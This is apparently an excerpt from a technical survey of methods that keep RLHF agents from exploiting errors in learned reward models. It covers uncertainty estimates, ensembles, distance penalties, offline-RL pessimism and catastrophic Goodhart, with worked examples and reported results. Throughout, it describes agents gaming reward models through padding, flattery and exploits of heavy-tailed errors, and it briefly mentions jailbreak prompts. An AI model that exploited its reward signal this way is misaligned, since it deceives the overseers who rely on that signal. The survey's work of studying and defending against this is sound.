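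Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) varies more of the network with a moderate amount of computation. It keeps each large weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 32,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. LoRA adapters change every layer, so the members of an ensemble can learn different features. Yang and colleagues report that such ensembles had done about as well in best-of-n sampling as ensembles of whole reward models, though critics had found their members too alike.

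Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. During scoring, it sets a random selection of the embedding's entries to zero, computes the score, and repeats this with other random selections. The spread of the scores is the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* applies this method with 20 random selections to a model trained with Direct Preference Optimization, using the reward implied by the trained policy as the score.

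### The Laplace approximation

A Bayesian method estimates which parameter values are plausible given the comparisons, and how much the score varies across them. The exact distribution of plausible values is infeasible to compute for a neural network, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters, without needing an ensemble. The steps below are for a single linear head, which gives an answer with embedding z the score r = θ·z.

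1. Choose a prior. Before seeing any data, each weight in θ has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ.
2. Find the posterior mode, the most plausible weights given the data. This is ordinary reward-model training with a penalty on large weights: θ* minimises −Σ log σ(θ·(z⁺ − z⁻)) + (λ/2)·‖θ‖², where z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers.
3. Measure how sharply the loss curves around θ*. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is H = Σ w·(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI, where w = p(1 − p) and p is the predicted probability of the human's choice. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹.
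4. Compute the predictive variance of an answer's score, zᵀH⁻¹z.

A steep loss means that small changes to the weights would fit the data much worse, so the data determine the weights closely. The factor w is 0.25 for a comparison at even odds and about 0.05 for one the model predicts with 95% confidence, so predictable comparisons do little to determine the weights.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, λ is 1, and the data consist of 100 evenly matched comparisons between answers that differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second. Then H has 26 and 1 on its diagonal. The standard deviation is 1/√26, or 0.20, for the answer (1, 0) and 1 for the answer (0, 1). It rises to 3 for (0, 3), which lies further out in the direction that nobody compared. With 1,000 comparisons instead of 100, the standard deviation for (1, 0) falls to 0.06 and the other two don't change, as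 should happen with an epistemic estimate.

The same formula shows that the estimate doesn't depend on whether the labels were right. If somebody reversed every label in the training set, θ* would change sign, but w and the products of embedding differences would stay the same, and so would H. A reward model trained on entirely wrong labels would therefore have the same uncertainty as one trained on correct labels. The predictive variance measures only how closely the comparisons determine the weights, given the network's features.

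Comparisons also don't fix the absolute level of the scores. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is the same for all answers to a prompt. The data never constrain its weight, because it cancels in every difference, and it adds the same variance to every answer's score. With a variance penalty, this lowers all the scores for that prompt equally, which is harmless. But with a penalty on the standard deviation, the shared variance shrinks the gaps between the answers' penalties, because the square root grows more slowly at higher values.

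The Hessian of a whole network is far too big, with about 4.9 × 10¹⁵ entries for 70 million parameters. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) compute it exactly for the final layer alone, where about 512 parameters give some 262,000 entries. They add the uncertainty estimate after ordinary training and use it to decide which comparisons people should label next. Their method draws one plausible set of scores from the posterior and pairs the best answer under those scores with a rival. It chooses the rival by weighing how strong each answer is and how uncertain its chance of winning is. Weighting the two equally required the fewest comparisons in tests on a standard numerical optimization problem.

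Yang and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters instead. The score isn't linear in the adapter weights, so they replace it with its linear approximation at the trained weights. The gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights then replaces z in the variance formula. For a linear head, this gradient is z.

### Bayesian reward models in best-of-n

Yang and colleagues tested in 2024 whether this kind of uncertainty prevents overoptimization. They followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues at a small scale. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, the proxy had 70 million parameters, and the agent had 1.4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts they drew 12,500 answers, which takes best-of-n to about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. They subtracted either k times the standard deviation or k times the variance from the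 proxy's score, for several values of k.

Without a penalty, the gold score of the selected answers began to fall at high n. Yang and colleagues report "considerable benefits" from the penalty, though they plot these benefits without stating their size. The penalty lowered the proxy score more as n grew, as one would expect if selection was reaching answers the model had little evidence about. The variance and standard-deviation penalties performed about equally, though variance was perhaps slightly better. An ordinary ensemble also clearly beat the single model, and applying the Laplace method to each member did better still.

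The paper's formula for combining the two methods probably understates the uncertainty. It treats the members' errors as independent, although members trained on the same comparisons share many of them. It also leaves out the disagreement between the members' scores, which an ordinary ensemble measures. The paper's conclusion extends the claims to reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-n.

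### Testing the estimates themselves

Most studies choose one uncertainty method and measure its effect on the agent, so a good result doesn't show whether the estimate was accurate. *RewardUQ* compares four methods on held-out preferences: the 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout, and the Laplace approximation on a linear head. It drops the weights w from the Hessian in the Laplace method to save compute. Since w is never above 0.25, this at least halves the standard deviation wherever the data outweigh the prior.

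Each method gives an answer a score r and an uncertainty u, and the interval for the answer is r ± β·u. The value of β was 2 for the small heads and dropout and 0.5 for the linear head. A prediction is correct if the preferred answer has the higher score, and confident if the intervals for the two answers don't overlap. This yields four kinds of prediction: confident and true (CT), unconfident and true (UT), confident and false (CF), and unconfident and false (UF). With T and F for the total numbers of true and false predictions, the ranking score is

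RS = CT/(T + α·F) − CF/(F + α·T).

At α = 0, the metric ignores overall accuracy and compares only the share of true predictions that are confident with the share of false predictions that are confident. At α = 1, it is the difference between the CT and CF rates. The comparison uses α = 0.2.

This score isn't ideal for choosing a defence against exploitation. Consider two reward models that each get 100 comparisons right and 10 wrong, with counts taken from an illustration in the paper:

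| | Confident, true | Confident, false | Share of errors that are confident | Ranking score at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 2 | 20% | 0.33 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 5 | 50% | 0.52 |

Model 2 ranks much higher and may well be the better choice for finding reliable training data. But a penalty on uncertainty misses confident errors, and Model 2 makes more than twice as many of them.

*RewardUQ* also checks whether the bounds hold. The two intervals give a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a person prefers one answer. The check sorts comparisons into bins by their lower bound and computes

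Σ (share of comparisons in the bin) × max(average lower bound − observed frequency, 0).

If the average lower bound in a bin is 70% and people preferred the answer 64% of the time, the bin adds 0.06 times its share of the data to the error. If they preferred it 80% of the time, the bin adds nothing. A model can get a perfect score by setting every lower bound to zero, so the measure is useful only together with the confidence rates. Every preference for one answer is a preference against the other, so the error for upper bounds is the same.

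The team tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons, and also trained on two other sets of about 77,000 and 273,000. They tested on RewardBench, a common benchmark for reward models. They started from Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that other researchers had already trained as reward models. The LoRA ensemble and dropout needed too much compute to test on models with more than 4 billion parameters.

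The Laplace head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the small heads did better on UltraFeedback. The size of the network and the model it started from mattered most. The two methods with a frozen network gained a lot from starting with a Skywork model. When they started from a generic Qwen 3 model, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adjust the whole network. The paper concludes that most earlier work, which started from generic models, could have done better. Part of the gain from the Skywork models probably comes simply from more preference data, since they had already learned from about 26 million comparisons, roughly a hundred times the largest training set in the study.

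The ranking score improved less and less as networks grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. Accuracy improved or levelled off with size, but the rate of confident errors fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose. Most methods were reasonably well calibrated. The error of the bounds was typically below 0.04, but it jumped sharply for the small heads on the generic 32-billion-parameter model.

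All these figures are averages over ordinary test answers, so they are weak evidence about the few answers an optimizer would pick out. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from the complications of training an agent.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

A reward model can also output a variance alongside its score. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this to study differences between people. They call the cause of these differences hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the labeller's income, the instructions the labeller followed, or the day of the week.

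Ordinary training provably handles hidden context like a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. At the best fit, an answer's predicted chances of winning add up to the same total as its actual chances, apart from a small correction for regularisation. Predicted chances rise with the score, so answers that win more often overall get higher scores. Under the Borda count, labellers can gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

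One test case shows how far the Borda count can depart from the average benefit. Answers lie on a line from 0 to 1. An answer below 0.8 has a value equal to its position for everybody. An answer above 0.8 is worth twice its position to half of the people and nothing to the other half, so its average value also equals its position. The answers at 0.9 and 0.4 both have a Borda count of 0.5, so ordinary training ranks them equally, although the first is worth more than twice as much on average. The learned scores in the experiment followed the Borda count closely.

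Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of scores. In the simpler version, this is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and for each comparison in which people chose a over b, training minimises

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. The variances are learnable because they change how reliably an answer wins. An answer with mean 1 beats an answer with mean 0 about 92% of the time if both have standard deviation 0.5. If the first answer's standard deviation rises to 3, it wins only 63% of the time. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores, so it can represent a population split into two camps.

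This variance differs from those that ensembles and the Laplace method estimate. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that it doesn't model uncertainty from limited data and need not shrink to zero even with infinite data. The network also predicts this variance, and nothing in the training loss forces it to be high for unfamiliar answers, so it doesn't protect against an agent that exploits gaps in the labels.

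Their main experiment uses a public dataset from Anthropic in which half of the comparisons are labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the reward model isn't told which is which. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variance in scores for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two together, so the method detected the mixture. They then took jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make chatbots give harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. The cautious versions of the models score each answer by the 1% quantile of its score distribution, which for a Gaussian is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

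| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

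Predicting a distribution helped only when the caution was added, and the models scored by their means did worse than the ordinary one. The best cautious version roughly halved the ordinary model's rate but was two points less accurate on helpfulness. These results come from reward models choosing between two given answers, and Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train an agent against those models.

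The quantile works here because a harmful answer that follows instructions well scores high with one set of labels and low with the other, while a refusal scores about the same with both. The cautious score would also reject mentioning the Pell Grant, which has a high variance and a 1% quantile equal to the majority's one-point loss. The developer wants the objection to prevail in the jailbreak case, but in the grant case the people who object merely outnumber the others. The variance doesn't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to look at the answers, which Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend doing before deployment.

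They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. If low-income students gained half a point from the grant answer instead of ten, the votes would still split 20 to 80, but the average effect would be a loss of 0.7.

Another option is to give the reward model the missing context. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) put example comparisons in the model's input, so that the same network can score answers by the preferences in those examples. For each new pair of answers, the model predicts a Beta distribution over the probability that one answer wins. The difference between the two answers' scores sets the mean μ, as usual, and a separate output sets the concentration τ, which is high when the model is confident. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% to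 70.8% as they added examples.

The confidence τ should be read with care because its training target depends on the number of examples N and the chosen λ, whether or not the examples are informative about the pair in question. Training balances the fit to each label against a penalty, weighted λ/N, for moving away from a uniform distribution. This penalty keeps the model from ever predicting certainty. Hong and colleagues show that for a single labelled comparison the best values are τ = 2 + N/λ and a mean of μ = (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ). At λ = 1, going from one example to sixteen raises the confidence from 3 to 18 and the mean from 67% to 94%.

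### A worst case over groups of people

If the groups are known or can be inferred, developers can train a reward model for each and decide explicitly how to weigh them. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train the agent to maximise the average score from whichever group is worst off, a principle they take from egalitarian theories of social choice. They also prove a lower bound on the gap between a policy trained with a single reward model and the best policy for a given group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the labels shrinks.

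The method has two stages. The first finds the groups. It starts with one reward model per group, assigns each labeller to the model that best predicts that labeller's choices, retrains each model on its own labellers' data, and repeats until the assignments settle. This requires knowing who gave each label and choosing the number of groups. The second stage trains the agent. It computes each group's average score under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest, and takes a reinforcement-learning step on that group's reward model with the usual KL penalty.

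The experiments used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of labellers instructed to prefer different kinds of answers. The assignment was correct after four rounds. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group had ten times as many labellers, accuracy rose to 72% for that group and fell to 42% for the smaller one, which is worse than guessing.

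Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untrained version. With the 10-to-1 mixture, agents trained on a single reward model won 45% to 46% of comparisons judged by the smaller group's preferences, on each of three pairs of groups. Agents trained on the worst-off group won 56% to 60%, with no loss for the larger group. Each rate comes from 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points, so the consistency across the three pairs is better evidence than the gap in any one pair.

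Like the minimum over an ensemble, this is a worst case over several reward models, but here taking the minimum is a decision about fairness. Ensemble members all estimate the judgement of one person or one population, so when they disagree, some of them are wrong, and the minimum guards against trusting a wrong one. Models of different groups can all be right even when their scores differ, because the groups want different things, and more labels won't bring the scores together.

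The two rules also take the minimum at different points. An ensemble takes the lowest score for each answer, while *MaxMin-RLHF* takes the lowest of the groups' average scores. Suppose two reward models give policy X's answer scores of 4 and 0 on one prompt, and 0 and 4 on another, while both give policy Y's answers a score of 1 on each prompt. Each model's average is 2 for X and 1 for Y, so X ranks higher under the *MaxMin-RLHF* rule. The lowest score for each answer is 0 for X and 1 for Y, so Y ranks higher under the ensemble rule.

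If the models represent two groups, X is the better policy, because each group gets something it values highly, whereas taking the minimum answer by answer would leave only bland answers. If the models are two estimates of the same person, X may be exploiting a different model's error on each prompt, and taking the minimum of the models' averages would miss this.

Taking the worst case over groups doesn't protect against exploitation within a group. The agent trains against one reward model per group, and the model for a small group is likely to have the fewest labels. A developer could train an ensemble for each group, score answers cautiously within it, and then compare the groups' averages. That comparison needs a common zero point, as the minimum over an ensemble does, because shifting one group's scores can change which group counts as worst off. The published algorithm compares the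 averages directly, so its choice of the worst-off group depends partly on the separate reward models' arbitrary zero points.

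## How is an agent kept within what the human model has seen?

One defence is to penalise the agent for answers unlike the ones that people labelled. Checking for this is easier than estimating how wrong the human model might be on a given answer. The labels limit the model's errors on familiar answers, but not where it extrapolates.

Unfamiliar answers can determine what the agent does even when they are rare. Suppose an agent draws 1,000 equally good answers, of which 990 resemble the labelled ones and ten don't. Suppose also that the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the familiar answers and 3 on the others. The largest error averages about 1 point among the 990 and about 4.6 points among the ten, and one of the ten gets the highest score about 99% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour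 and Mohri, 2026) describes the same problem in learned simulators. Developers train a simulator to be accurate on average, but an agent's score depends on the errors along the paths it discovers, and one badly modelled step is enough to distort that score if the agent can return to it.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the agent produces more answers like the winner and searches from there, while the labelled data do not change. Dann and colleagues respond by retraining the simulator against the agent. The methods below leave the human model unchanged and restrict the agent instead.

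### Deductions and halting states

The clearest versions of the idea come from offline reinforcement learning for robots, where an agent can train inside a simulator that predicts, from the recorded data, what each action leads to. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce the reward at every step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where s is the situation, a the action and u an upper bound on the simulator's error there. The weight λ comes out of a derivation. A policy's return in the simulator differs from its real return only because the simulator sometimes predicts the wrong next situation. If no step can earn more than r_max, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, then no situation is worth more than r_max/(1 − γ). Setting λ = γ·r_max/(1 − γ) therefore covers the most that a prediction error can be worth.

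With that λ, the return under r̃ is a lower bound on the real return of every policy, and the guarantee for lower bounds carries over. The policy that does best under r̃ has a real return of at least

η(π) − 2λ·ε(π)

for any rival policy π, where η(π) is the rival's real return and ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along its path in the simulator. The policy that produced the data has a small ε, so the new policy should at least roughly match it.

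With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, this λ equals 99, so an error bound of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward, nearly the most a step can earn. Yu and colleagues tune λ by hand, and their u isn't a proven bound. They train several simulators, each of which predicts an outcome and a standard deviation, and use the largest predicted standard deviation as u. A network won't necessarily predict more noise in unfamiliar situations, which was also the weakness of reward models that output a variance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents disagreement between the simulators as the typical measure in methods of this kind, and that measure is meant to detect missing data.

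The deduction helped anyway. Yu and colleagues tested it on twelve standard datasets of simulated walking and running, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Their agent beat the same algorithm without the deduction on eleven of them, though some of the margins were small next to the spread between runs. It did poorly on data from a single half-trained policy, scoring 17.8 on one such set where a method that stayed close to the recorded behaviour scored 81.3. They also built two tasks that the data didn't demonstrate. In one, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah running, but the reward was for jumping. The agent scored 4,017 under the new reward, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run. It could do this because the deduction is based on estimated error, which lets an agent leave the data wherever the simulator still seems reliable.

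In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) instead sort every pair of situation and action into "known", where the simulator's error is provably at most α, and "unknown". In the simulator, an unknown pair sends the agent to a state called HALT, where it stays permanently and receives a reward of −κ at every step. In practice nobody can prove the error bound, so they train four simulators and call a pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold.

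With unlimited data, what remains of the loss against the best policy is at most

(2·R_max/(1 − γ))·E[γ^T],

where R_max is the largest reward in either direction and T is the first step at which the best policy would enter unknown territory. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, this allows a loss of 73 points if the best policy gets there at step 100, but only 1.3 points if it gets there at step 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method that learns from the same data can do much better.

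Their agent had the best average score on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, and the strongest earlier method had the best on 5. Without the HALT state, the agent learned well at first but then, on several tasks, got rapidly worse after a few hundred updates, which is consistent with it exploiting the simulator. On the twelve datasets that Yu and colleagues used, the agent with the HALT state averaged 64.4, against 36.6 for MOPO. This comparison doesn't show whether a hard limit works better than a deduction, because the two methods also differ in how they measure uncertainty and train the policy. Yu and colleagues argue for the deduction because it lets an agent take a few risky steps and come back.

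The human model usually scores a language model's answer to one prompt as a single step, so MOReL's rule amounts to giving a fixed low score to any answer on which the ensemble disagrees too much. That score has to be low on the reward model's own scale. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a run with zero further reward instead of a large negative one, but zero might be a high score from a reward model whose zero point is arbitrary.

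### Distance from the labelled answers

For reward models, the most direct measure of familiarity compares an answer's embedding with the embeddings of the answers in the preference data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, call their method AdvPO. They collect the embeddings of all the labelled answers, preferred and rejected alike, into one matrix,

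M = λI + Σ e·eᵀ,

where λ is now a small constant that keeps M invertible. For a new answer with embedding e, they prove that with high probability

|true score − predicted score| ≤ b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e) + constant,

where b depends on the data and on how much confidence one wants. The quantity eᵀM⁻¹e is small if many labelled answers point in the direction of e, and large if few do. It takes very little computation, since M⁻¹ can be worked out in advance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and it treats the true score as nearly linear in the embedding, so the bound is silent about anything that the embedding leaves out.

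The AdvPO formula resembles the predictive variance zᵀH⁻¹z of the Laplace approximation, but it's built from the answers themselves, while H is built from the differences between the two answers in each pair. The two can give very different results. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for accuracy and one for politeness. In each of 100 evenly matched comparisons, both answers have a politeness of 1, and only one is accurate. With λ = 1, the AdvPO formula gives an uncertainty of 0.10 (before multiplying by b) for the politeness direction, since every labelled answer was polite. The Laplace formula gives 1, the value it would have without any data, because nobody compared a polite answer with a rude one. An agent that becomes ever more polite moves in a direction that looks well covered under the AdvPO formula, even though the labels never determined how much politeness should count towards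 the score.

Zhang and colleagues don't deduct this uncertainty answer by answer. They imagine an adversary who picks the least favourable last-layer weights within the plausible range, but has to use the same weights for all of the agent's answers. Let g be the average embedding of the agent's answers minus the average embedding of a set of reference answers, such as good answers written by people. The adversary's best move then lowers the agent's average advantage over the references by

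b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

AdvPO is gentler than a rule that penalises each answer separately. Suppose one answer lies 3 units out in a direction the training data doesn't cover, and another lies 3 units out the opposite way. The separate rule penalises both, but under AdvPO the two deviations cancel, because any weights that overrate one answer must underrate the other. This cancellation depends on the score being linear in the embedding, and an agent that exploits unrelated errors on different prompts could escape the penalty.

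Their first experiment followed the gold-model design, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter proxies. Under PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. The uncertainty estimate generally rose as the gap between the two scores widened, and it tracked that gap more closely than the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did. Under AdvPO, the gold score stayed high.

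They then trained on real human preferences. Human labellers joined GPT-4 in comparing answers in pairs, because GPT-4 alone favoured answers based on their position.

| AdvPO against | Chat: win / tie / lose (%) | Summaries: win / tie / lose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Three-model ensemble with a variance penalty | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
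| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

Much of AdvPO's large lead on summaries came from the reference answers. When ordinary PPO also had them, AdvPO's margin shrank from 57 points to 16, and AdvPO without them lost to the full version by about as much as PPO did. Zhang and colleagues also built the ensemble that AdvPO beat from smaller reward models than the one AdvPO used, to keep the total size comparable. An ensemble of full-size models would have been harder to beat.

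### Distance from the starting model's answers

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, first change what the reward model represents and then measure distance in the new representation. Their reward model, InfoRM, squeezes each answer x into a short random code s and computes the score from s alone. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β·I(X; S | Y),

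where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and Y is the human preference. The first term rewards codes that predict which answer people preferred. The second penalises codes that carry anything else about the answer, such as its length for its own sake. Because neither term can be computed directly, the practical objective is the usual Bradley–Terry fit minus a KL penalty that pulls each answer's code towards a standard Gaussian.

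Miao and colleagues then take answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of their codes, and deduct a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

from each answer's score during training. This distance counts in units of the normal spread. A step of 2 is four standard deviations in a direction where the starting model's answers vary by 0.5, and only half of one where they vary by 4.

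Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out answers with typical signs of exploitation, such as padding, excessive caution or missing the question. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the codes for those answers lay far outside the cluster of codes for the starting model's answers. If the codes are roughly Gaussian, the squared distance from the cluster's centre has a known distribution, so they could also measure the share of answers so distant that they would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. That share stayed low early in training and then rose steeply, which suggests it could be used as a signal to stop training.

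In comparisons judged by GPT-4, agents trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty beat those trained on an ensemble of reward models on every model and dataset in the main tables. This held whether the ensemble's score was the mean, the worst case or the mean with a variance penalty. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and prompts that test helpfulness, the InfoRM agents won 45.5% of comparisons and lost 16.7% against the worst-case ensemble. Most of that advantage came from the reward model, since InfoRM with the penalty won only 28.2% and lost 24.2% against InfoRM alone on the same prompts. The penalty helped more on prompts that test harmlessness, where the figures were 39.2% and 16.3%. GPT-4 both judged the comparisons and labelled the exploitation, so any form of exploitation that GPT-4 rates highly would not show up in either.

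The link between distance and exploitation also held only for InfoRM's codes. In an ordinary reward model's internal representation, Miao and colleagues found that outliers were scattered and often harmless. They describe the penalty as equivalent to pessimism in InfoRM's code space. Its formula has the same form as the AdvPO bound, but Σ is calculated from the starting model's answers, while M is calculated from labelled ones. An answer typical of the starting model therefore counts as familiar even if nobody has labelled anything like it.

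### What the KL penalty restrains

The KL penalty in standard training also measures distance from the starting policy and doesn't use the labelled comparisons. If people labelled answers from a different model or an older version, staying close to the starting policy may not keep the agent close to the answers they labelled.

The penalty also treats changes in probability the same way whether they improve answers or exploit the reward model. Suppose the starting policy ends one answer in ten with a flattering phrase that the reward model overrates. Using the phrase every time incurs a penalty of log 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the same policy finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, producing that proof every time incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats. Miao and colleagues similarly argue that penalties on individual word choices rule out many good answers along with the bad ones. On the helpfulness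 prompts above, their distance penalty won 57% of comparisons and lost 13% against a KL penalty on the same reward model. On the harmlessness prompts, it won only 30% and lost 24.2%.

A third weakness is that KL divergence is an average over outputs, so a policy can occasionally do something extreme while adding very little to the divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when this matters. They write the human model's score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error, and ask how heavy the tail of X is. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, that is, if e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. They prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any nonzero limit on KL divergence, some policy reaches the target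 within the limit.

The construction raises the probability of scoring above a threshold t to c/t, which adds about c or more to the average score. For example, if the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t² and c = 10, the construction raises that probability to 10/t and adds about 10 or more to the average score.

- At t = 1,000, the new policy exceeds the threshold once in 100 answers. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats.
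- At t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 answers. The KL divergence is about 0.00015 nats.

The average score rises by at least about ten points in both versions, and the more extreme version needs less KL divergence. If scores were Gaussian with standard deviation one, the same rise would take at least 50 nats. Since the policy barely differs from the starting policy, true quality V barely changes either, provided that V has light tails. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

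Taking the minimum over an ensemble doesn't remove the problem by itself. If five members have independent errors that each exceed t with probability 1/t², all five exceed it with probability 1/t¹⁰. That probability is far smaller, but the tail is still heavy, so the theorem still applies. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score does prevent the problem.

If the error X and the true quality V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy under a KL penalty reaches any level of true quality as the penalty shrinks. This result can't fully describe real reward models, because Gao and colleagues measured true quality falling as optimization went on. Kwa and colleagues themselves doubt that error and quality are independent in practice.

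Two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were tested on tens of thousands of random or generated texts. The scores looked close to Gaussian in most tests, with one ambiguous case. A direct search for texts that the larger model overrated found no catastrophic exploit: a policy that used the best text found 1% of the time would gain about 0.03 points at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. The evidence covers only two small models, and it describes their overall scores, not the errors in those scores. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

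### Treating unfamiliar situations as possibly bad

A distance penalty simply assumes that unfamiliar means risky. Two Bayesian accounts derive that caution from what the agent doesn't know.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward function with certain situations in mind. In its example, a robot has to reach a goal across dirt and grass, and the designer writes a reward function that favours keeping to the dirt. The designer never thinks about lava, because the training environment has none, but the robot later encounters it.

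A robot that takes the reward function literally treats lava as whatever the function happens to imply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants. Let w be the true weights on the features of a path, such as the number of steps on each terrain, and w̃ the weights the designer wrote down. They assume that designers tend to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

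P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β·w·φ(w̃)),

where φ(w̃) lists the average features of the paths that an agent following w̃ takes there, and β measures how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over w. No path in training crosses lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero whatever the designer writes, and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. After seeing the reward function, the robot knows exactly as much about the value of lava as it did before.

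To act on this, the robot draws a sample of plausible weights w₁, …, w_n and chooses the path ξ with the best worst case:

maximise over ξ: min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ).

Suppose the written reward function gives −1 for each step on dirt and, by default, 0 for lava. One route takes ten steps on dirt and the other takes four across lava. A robot that takes the function literally crosses the lava, for a score of 0 against −10. If the true weight on lava could be anything from −10 to 10, the average over plausible weights is still 0, so a robot that accounts for this uncertainty by maximising the average score also crosses. A robot that compares the routes by their worst scores across a thorough sample of plausible weights gets close to −40 for the lava and −10 for the dirt, so it walks around. The same rule would also keep it off an unfamiliar footpath that was perfectly good.

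In tests on small grid maps, the risk-averse agents entered lava much less often than agents that followed the written reward. The same reasoning applies to features that always occur together in training. If two sensors each always give a particular reading at the goal, the agent can't tell from the written reward which sensor the designer was relying on, so a cautious agent prefers places where both sensors agree.

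*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs neither a designer nor a list of features. The agent has a large class of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about what observations and rewards would follow any course of action. At every step it ranks the models by their probability given everything so far, and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the models it kept. A β closer to 1 makes the set larger and the agent more pessimistic. Since such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, it can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or an existing policy known to be safe.

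Their first theorem states that, for any small δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never itself cause an event of a kind that has not yet happened in its history. The designers don't need to specify in advance which events they fear. The second theorem states that the value of the agent's policy comes to be at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability that the agent defers to the mentor goes to zero.

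Both depend on the true world-model being among the models. The first also needs the class to contain a second model that is identical to the true one until the event happens and then gives no reward ever again. No observation made before the event can distinguish the two. If this second model is in the agent's set, any action that brings the event about has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent defers instead.

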